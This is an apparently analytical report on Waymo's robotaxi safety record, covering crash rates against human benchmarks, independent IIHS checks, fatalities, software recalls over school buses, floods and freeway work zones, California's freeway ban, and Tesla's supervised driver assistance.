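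Critics also object that the company judges its own case. In the process that Favarò and colleagues describe, the people who write the safety case work separately from those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. This is better than having engineers approve their own work, but everyone works for a company that earns money by putting cars on the road. Waymo also points to its published research and to its record over 271 million driverless miles, which it says shows fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. The journalist David Zipper (2026) disputes that conclusion, as well as the inference that regulations delaying robotaxis cause deaths.

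Without the numerical targets, outsiders can examine how Waymo's cars have performed on the road, but they can't tell how close a release came to failing its review, or whether managers approved it despite a missed target. Favarò and colleagues leave the targets out. They argue that industry and regulators must agree on what to measure before they can agree on minimum values. Some of Waymo's other papers explain how it sets particular targets. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because a badly chosen number could encourage companies to improve the measurement instead of the driving, but Waymo could publish the targets it already uses internally without asking every company to adopt them.

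## Waymo's crash record over 271 million driverless miles

Waymo publishes how often its cars crash, though not its release targets. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark, the number that average drivers would have had over the same distance on comparable streets. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for the benchmark) and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

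The counts below are back-calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They ignore any uncertainty in the benchmark.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
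| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo (without Atlanta) | 286 | 13 | 95% | 92–98% |

The most striking result therefore rests on three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, and the true number may be higher. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report says that someone died or had an incapacitating injury, and it lists the severity as unknown until it has the report. The Phoenix figures include only one such crash, but two in the area may qualify. A motorcyclist died in Tempe in September 2025. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Even if the true total were six, the reduction would be 90%.

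### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo gets the data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies running automated cars. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and for each one it records the worst injury to anyone, inside or outside its car, in the whole sequence of collisions. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or the Waymo was legally parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either.

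The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers over Waymo's distance would be about 696 injury crashes, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

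Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. It divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and six times in the centre. If Waymo drives three quarters of its miles in the centre, the human benchmark is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6, or five crashes per million miles.

The mileage data behind this benchmark are annual averages, so they can't account for the time of day. A separate Waymo study of 127 million miles does. According to the company's post, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific*, the share of miles driven overnight is about four times as high for its cars as for people, and its cars crash less than people at every time of day. They had 359 fewer injury crashes than expected, and 53% of that reduction was between 8 pm and 4 am. More drivers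 are drunk or tired during those hours, so the advantage over a sober, alert driver is presumably smaller.

CleanTechnica's editor argues that Waymo's cars should be compared with other new cars, which have better safety equipment than older ones. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re made that comparison using insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer equipment explains little of the gap.

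### What kinds of crashes Waymo avoids

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, sorted crashes from the first 56.7 million miles into 11 types. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer in which an airbag opened (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. The reductions were 92% for pedestrians and 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. No type of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers, though some types are so rare that the study could have missed a moderate increase.

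The figures through June 2026 follow the same pattern, with nearly five times the mileage.

| Injury crashes by type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
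| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, other drivers seem to be running into the Waymo. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, half the time while it was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 more, someone crashed into a moving one. Two of the crashes involved no contact with the Waymo.

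Responsibility was mixed or unclear in the other four. In one, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale. The car braked hard, ran over his foot at 4 mph, and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted the car off. Staying still was also harmful here, though after the Cruise crash Koopman recommended that cars do so until they had located everyone nearby. In another case, a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 mph before hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica. The company says a human driver could not have slowed as much, but a more careful driver might have approached more slowly.

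### The Insurance Institute's study

Waymo wrote most of the comparisons of its own crash rate with that of human drivers, so critics can reasonably ask whether it chose favourable methods. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed minor crashes from the driverless total rather than adding estimated crashes to the human total.

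They collected federal reports on automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and read the descriptions of 977 incidents. They excluded incidents that happened on private property, had a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 159 of the remaining 736 crashes. Of those 159, 64 involved driverless Waymos.

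Those 64 crashes over 50 million miles are a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower (60% to 75%) than the human rate of 4.06. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent (68% to 89%). Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, although this figure is based on two crashes. Waymos had three crashes with cyclists, a rate slightly above that of human drivers, but three is too few to conclude much, and the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to more than three times it.

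The Waymo was empty in 31 of those 64 crashes, which left fewer people to injure. People were hurt, or may have been, in 6 of those 31 crashes and in 15 of the 33 with someone in the Waymo. If crashes with empty Waymos had caused injuries as often as the others, the 81% reduction would be roughly 74%. Waymo notes that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags open have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries.

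Teoh and colleagues' results aren't entirely independent of Waymo. Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers to write guidelines for such comparisons. Teoh and colleagues also had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, because no federal rule requires companies to report mileage. But mileage errors alone could explain the 68% reduction only if Waymo had actually driven about 16 million of the 50 million miles it reported.

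### Why San Francisco looks different

The reduction that Teoh and colleagues found was much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles.

| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% | 82% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% | 78% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% | 76% |

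In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% above the human rate, but this could be due to chance, since it had driven only about half a million miles there and crashed twice. Chance is less likely to explain why the reduction was smaller in San Francisco, where the interval is 4% to 58%, than in Phoenix, where it is 66% to 84%.

Waymo crashed somewhat more often in San Francisco than in the other two large cities, but most of the difference comes from the low human rate. Gaps in police records seem to be part of the reason for that low rate. Waymo (2025) explains in its data notes that California's records systematically undercount crashes that only damage property, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the San Francisco result. The study's counts support this. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes on record around San Francisco, 44% in Los Angeles,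 and 29% in Phoenix, where drivers must report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California. The results for the three cities are much more alike when only injury crashes are counted, though Waymo had just 14 of those.

Geography also affects the comparison, because Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself, while Teoh and colleagues' human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. Dividing their injury rates by 0.68, to allow for unreported crashes, and comparing the results with Waymo's benchmarks shows the size of this effect. The adjusted rates and the benchmarks are almost the same in Phoenix (2.0 and 1.95 per million miles) and Los Angeles (2.6 and 2.5), but in San Francisco they are 1.9 and 6.7.

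Waymo's higher benchmark is probably closer to the truth for dense city streets, but it strongly affects the overall result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes expected from human drivers. With the lower benchmark there, Waymo's cars would still be much safer than the average driver, but their overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71% instead of 82%.

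### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but news reports describe at least three that involved its driverless cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a vehicle travelling at extreme speed hit another, which then struck an empty Waymo standing in traffic. NBC Bay Area reported that one person died and seven were injured, and described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. According to the company's account in Boing Boing (2025), another vehicle hit the motorcyclist less than a second later, and its driver fled.

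The third crash happened in Dallas in August 2026 and began much like the Cruise crash. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo going about 24 mph. The Waymo slowed but still made contact, and the pedestrian died in hospital. Police said nobody was at fault. All three crashes followed a collision or mistake by someone else.

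The Dallas crash happened after the period covered by the June figures and outside the five cities, so it isn't included here. That leaves two known fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. Its cars therefore probably have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, but the record doesn't establish that. Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

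RAND's 275 million miles are enough only if the fleet has had no deaths. At the human rate used here, a fleet with two fatal crashes must drive about 286 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers, and a fleet with three must drive about 352 million.

Six is also a rough estimate. Waymo found, in the post reprinted by CleanTechnica, that drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. Waymo probably spends more of its time on slow streets than people do, which would lower the expected number of deaths, but it also drives more at night, which would raise it.

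The 95% reduction in serious crashes would imply at least as large a reduction in deaths only if Waymo's serious crashes were no more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers. The same assumption weakened Bishop's proposal to count crashes instead of deaths. By the benchmarks above, roughly one in ten serious human crashes is fatal, while two of Waymo's three serious crashes were probably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe. Three crashes are far too few to show that Waymo's are deadlier, and the count may be missing some nonfatal injuries, but they are a reason not to assume a 95% reduction in deaths.

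### Harm that the crash rate leaves out

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although that car was not cleared for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. According to Understanding AI, more than two minutes later an SUV steered around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

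Under Waymo's rules, this crash doesn't count against it because nothing touched its car. Police data leave out similar cases with human drivers, so the rule is fair as a comparison. But driverless cars may cause this kind of harm more often than people do, because they stop when they can't continue. The crash also happened on a freeway, where the benchmark doesn't apply. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the state has since barred Waymo from freeways after problems in work zones.

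The crash rates also don't include near misses or blocked emergency crews, such as the ambulance crew reportedly obstructed in Austin. The transport journalist Andrew Hawkins writes that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete.

Waymo's fleet is too small for city-wide figures to be a useful test of its benefit, although other critics use them this way. Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and that deaths rose from 26 to 27. In 2024, Waymo drove about 0.13% of the surface-street miles in the wider San Francisco area. Its share in the city itself was higher, but even a fleet that never crashed would need to drive several per cent of the miles to make a visible difference.

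The published rates also combine every version of the software since 2020. Recent versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown so fast, and they seem to be improving. Teoh and colleagues found that the rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, and the Los Angeles Times also found a falling rate in its own analysis of federal data. The latest release could still have a new fault that doesn't show up in these trends.

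Waymo argues that its low crash rates show its cars can handle the challenging situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving. This argument is persuasive for red-light runners and pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars, which a fleet this size meets regularly, but much weaker for very rare situations. A fault that seriously injured someone once every 100 million miles would have added about three crashes to Waymo's record, and the reduction in serious crashes would still be 90%.

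## Waymo's recalls over school buses, floods and freeway work zones

Waymo's crash rates leave out faults that haven't yet caused a crash. Several of these became known as the fleet grew. In 2025 and 2026 the company issued six software recalls and repeatedly suspended parts of its service.

A software recall is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect that the company fixes by changing the software. The cars usually stay in service, and the fix often comes before the notice. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes one from May 2025. Waymo's software had sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar barriers, and its cars hit them at low speed at least seven times between 2022 and 2024, injuring no one. Waymo had updated every affected car by late December 2024, but federal law still required it to report the defect.

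| Recall | Cars | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting chains, gates and similar barriers | Software update, finished before the recall |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moving off while a school bus was still signalling drivers to stop | Software update, finished before the recall |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | Narrower operating limits at first |
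| June 2026 | 3,871 | Driving into freeway work zones | Software update, finished that month |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving into closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips while Waymo works on the software |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off against an officer's hand signal | Software update, finished before the recall |

The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts the June recall as the company's sixth, so the two in November bring the total to eight. The number of cars rises from row to row mainly because Waymo's fleet was growing. The cars share software, so a fault in one is usually a fault in nearly all of them.

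### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. The agency noted in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

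In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The older feature caused this only after the new prediction method gave it wrong information, so testing either part alone could have missed the problem.

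Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. At two million miles a week, the cars drove about 17 million miles between then and mid-November. Waymo knows of 12 citations that resulted from the fault, or one per 1.4 million miles. If Waymo had tried the release for a million miles first, it would have had about an even chance of getting no citation. The company's own monitoring could also have caught the fault, since it found the first known case, which had not led to a citation.

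Waymo sent a fix to all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided on a recall, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that five happened in November and one on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would comply. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused and said its recent fixes were sufficient.

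On 12 January 2026 another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, this time because of a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the empty car stopped for the bus and sent remote assistance staff a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The November fix had stopped the software from treating its own car as an obstruction, which was not the cause here. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and five human drivers also passed it.

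NHTSA opened a review of the fix on 6 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. The agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

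The fault had lasted only about nine weeks before the fix, so a majority of violations after it is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems if they were spread over the whole following year. But if they ended in March, as the lack of later citations suggests, the period after the fix was at most 19 weeks. More violations in those 19 weeks than in the first nine would mean that the weekly number fell by no more than about half.

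### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymos stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. Six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters for several minutes on their way to the burning substation.

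City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone with the company. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually reached one of its chief executives, who suspended the service at his demand. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

The dead traffic lights caused a surge of requests that overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistance staff. Human drivers also have trouble with dead lights, but they don't all wait for help from the same staff.

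San Francisco officials have since concluded that driverless taxis work well in ordinary conditions and poorly in unusual ones. The city now uses digital boundaries to keep the taxis away from large events.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. By Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

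Waymo doesn't explain in its filing why the software slowed the car without stopping it, or why the fault affected only faster roads. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous, as the crash near the Golden Gate Bridge showed. Slowing down early could have saved Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, but deep water can carry off a car even when it's moving slowly.

Waymo changed its operating limits the same day, using weather controls and new maps to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. It had no permanent remedy yet, and NHTSA told Waymo to amend the filing to describe one.

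Despite the new limits, Waymo's cars were still entering flooded streets, so in May the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Particle.news' *Waymo Suspends Freeway Routes and Pauses Service in Several Cities* lists Atlanta and several Texas cities among the places affected. By October the company said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

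Within hours, a company can restrict where its cars drive, while new software takes weeks or months to write and test, so tighter restrictions are the natural remedy in an emergency. Avoiding only the risky roads at risky times requires predicting where it will flood. Suspending service across a whole city doesn't require that prediction, but it also stops all the trips that would have been safe.

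### Thirteen cars in closed work zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The first work-zone incursions it reported to NHTSA came the following spring. According to the company's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a planned work zone on 11 April, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes meant to help its cars recognise and respond to closures.

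On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones closing off lanes and into active roadworks. Elliot Slade, who took a Waymo on the freeway that week, wrote that it accelerated to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it (SFist, 2026). *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* (Transport Topics) reports that none of the 13 work-zone incursions in April and May caused a collision or injury.

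Waymo said that in the May incursions its software may have failed to recognise the work zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If the software put avoiding another hazard first, a car could have detected the cones correctly and still driven between them, because the software rated the alternative as worse. The company didn't say what the other hazards were.

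Twelve of the 13 incursions happened on two days. Identical software makes such clusters likely. If 20 human drivers pass a badly marked closure every night, and each independently has a 1% chance of driving into it, one will do so about every five nights, and two will rarely do so on the same night. If the drivers are replaced by 20 cars whose software misreads 1% of closures, and every car reads a given closure the same way, all 20 will drive in on about one night in 100 and none will on the other nights.

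The average is the same in both cases, but 20 cars in one work zone endanger its crew far more than one car does. A fleet can go months without an incident before it encounters a layout that its software misreads. Real cars fall between these extremes, because each arrives at a slightly different moment, with different traffic around it.

Shared software also has an advantage, because one fix can reach every car. Waymo updated its fleet between 16 and 29 June. The new version was better at recognising freeway work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also improved how it handles planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a work zone.

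Freeway driving resumed on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public rides returned on 29 July, beginning in Phoenix.

### The incursions after the fix

The repair failed during the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of the recall filings, adds that cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closures. A car that entered a closed lane could continue at high speed.

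| Date in 2026 | Incursions | What marked the closure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Ramp-closure signs |
| 19 April | 5 | Ramp-closure signs |
| 18 May | 7 | Cones |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles |
| 9 November | 3 | Cones |

These counts can't show whether the June update made incursions less frequent, because Waymo had more cars by the autumn and had added Austin to its freeway service, so its cars may have passed many more closures. But even after the cars got better at recognizing work zones in general, they still failed to recognize some arrangements of cones and vehicles.

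Two incidents in early November drew the attention of California's DMV. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo briefly moved onto the shoulder to try to pass officers who were running a traffic break, in which police cars slow down all the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

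A traffic break resembles a work zone in that drivers must give up their usual right to use the road. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but according to Waymo, only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the improvement would not have applied on a freeway with no roadworks. Similarly, the school bus fix didn't help when a remote agent gave the wrong answer. Engineers who have just seen cars misread a situation naturally fix that situation, but it is hard to know how broadly to define it.

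On 6 November Waymo adjusted its operating limits so its cars would encounter fewer freeway closures. Three days later the last three cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, then took its driverless cars off freeways altogether. As with the floods, it first tried to avoid only the dangerous places and withdrew more broadly when that failed.

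### An officer hidden by traffic

The other recall in November concerns a situation similar to the flagger at a red light. In May 2026, according to Tiền Phong, a Waymo reached a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The software recognised the signal to stop, and the car stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.

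Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction while it couldn't see the officer. In 2018, Uber's software similarly stopped using information it still needed when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

This is the only collision Waymo has linked to the fault. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company finished the update on 6 November, about six months after the crash, and filed the recall on 19 November.

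In this crash, the San Antonio flood and the original school bus fault, the software detected the hazard and began to respond, but then drove on too soon or slowed when it should have stopped. The May work-zone incursions may fit the same pattern. As with Uber's car, the software could have scored well on a test of recognition alone. To find these faults, a test has to cover the whole encounter, with traffic moving in front of the sensors and other rules competing for priority.

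### California's ban and Waymo's defence

On 11 November California's DMV barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for testing and for public service. The DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering places where people were working. It stressed that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and the repairs Waymo made after May.

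Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets on the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The company still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that nobody had been hurt on the freeways. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, it called the two November recalls standard steps in validating and refining its technology. Waymo has defended itself in earlier disputes by citing its overall crash record, but that record covers city streets and counts only crashes, so it can't show whether the cars are safe around freeway work zones.

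The absence of injuries is only partly reassuring. If each of the 24 incursions had carried the same independent chance of injuring someone, zero injuries would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a chance above about 12% per incursion. The actual evidence is weaker because many of the incursions happened in clusters and may have involved the same few work zones. If seven cars pass through one site while its crew is at the far end, for example, we learn little about what would happen with the crew close by.

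Road workers have reason to worry about even a small chance that a driverless car will enter a work zone. Infobae reports that transport unions and road workers' associations have renewed their warnings about driverless cars near maintenance crews, who often prevent accidents by making eye contact with a driver. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, and a full comparison would require knowing how often. Waymo has a stronger case on school buses, because several human drivers made the same error at the same bus.

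The ban also has drawbacks. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* notes that it could make trips longer and more expensive, and some passengers will presumably choose a human driver instead. Still, the DMV left Waymo free to operate on city streets, where its record is strongest, so the restriction targets the known problem fairly precisely. It is reasonable for a regulator to lose patience when a fault returns after a company has reported fixing it.

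States are also changing their rules for driverless cars. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reported in spring 2026 that driverless cars in California had been escaping penalties for traffic violations, but that this was about to change. According to Texas Public Radio, Texas now requires companies to register their driverless fleets and prepare emergency plans with local police.

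At the end of November Waymo was still working on its freeway remedy. California will lift the ban only when the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV hasn't published a numerical standard for that evidence. Waymo's cars would have to handle about 3,000 closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that they wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000, by the same arithmetic that RAND used for deaths. The closures would have to be different, because sending 3,000 cars past the same row of cones would mostly test the same decision repeatedly.

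## Tesla's use of human drivers to cover rare situations

Waymo has to convince California that its software can handle freeway closures with nobody at the wheel. Tesla has mostly avoided that burden by selling software that isn't reliable enough to drive alone and making the owner responsible for supervising it. It uses recordings from customers' cars to improve the software. The product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2 driver assistance on the industry's scale, which means the human must watch for hazards and take over when necessary. In *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, Tesla stresses that the level describes who is responsible, not how capable the software is. A camera inside the car monitors the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond to warnings, the car slows to a stop.

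This arrangement seems well suited to rare situations. If the software mishandles a flagger at a red light, the owner can take over. A driverless taxi that made a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles would be unusable, but a company can sell the same software to drivers if they catch nearly all of its mistakes.

### Learning from customers' cars

In April 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said customers would reach 10 billion miles on FSD within weeks, according to *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026), an article on the enthusiast site Tesla North. Ten billion miles is about 37 times Waymo's driverless total.

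In the easier of Koopman's two examples, with 100 kinds of surprise, Tesla's customers would meet each kind about 100 times in 10 billion miles, while Waymo's cars would meet each about three times in 271 million. The repeats matter because a network usually needs more than a few examples to learn from. But if the tail is as heavy as in the harder example, with 100,000 kinds, even Tesla's fleet would meet only about 9.5% of them, compared with 0.3% for Waymo's.

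Most of the video from so many cars is routine, so the usual approach is to save a short clip when something suggests trouble, such as hard braking or the driver taking over. Engineers then look for similar clips, label them, retrain the network and test the new version. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes much the same cycle for the company's own cars. Takeovers are especially useful because they show both what the software was doing and what a person did instead. Tesla trains its network to imitate good human driving, so cars that people drive themselves can also supply examples. Tesla estimates that its American customers drive more than 30 billion miles a year by hand.

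The cycle works only if something flags the clip. A wrong prediction can go unnoticed if the drive ends safely, as on Uber's laps in Tempe. Waymo argues that human supervisors can handle new situations without realising it, and calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy "a false summit". Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in driverless testing.

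### Why supervision gets harder as the software improves

Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles, and drivers fail to catch one mistake in 1,000. The car crashes once every million miles. An update then makes mistakes ten times rarer, but drivers relax and miss one in 100. The car still crashes once every million miles. If they miss one in 50, it crashes twice as often as before the update.

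Drivers have good reason to relax when a car rarely makes mistakes. A commuter whose car makes a mistake every ten miles has a daily reminder to keep watching, but someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would see a mistake only about once a year if the car made one every 10,000 miles. Even Uber's operator in Tempe, whose job was to watch the road, was streaming a television show.

The most detailed evidence about Tesla drivers comes from crashes involving Autopilot, the company's more basic driver assistance system. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) says the agency began investigating in August 2021 because Teslas using Autopilot kept hitting stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA later examined 143 crashes in detail, and in 109 it could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of those, the driver would have had at least five seconds,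 and in 19 of the 59, more than ten. At 65 mph a car travels about 480 feet in five seconds, which usually leaves time to brake or steer away. The wider set of 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

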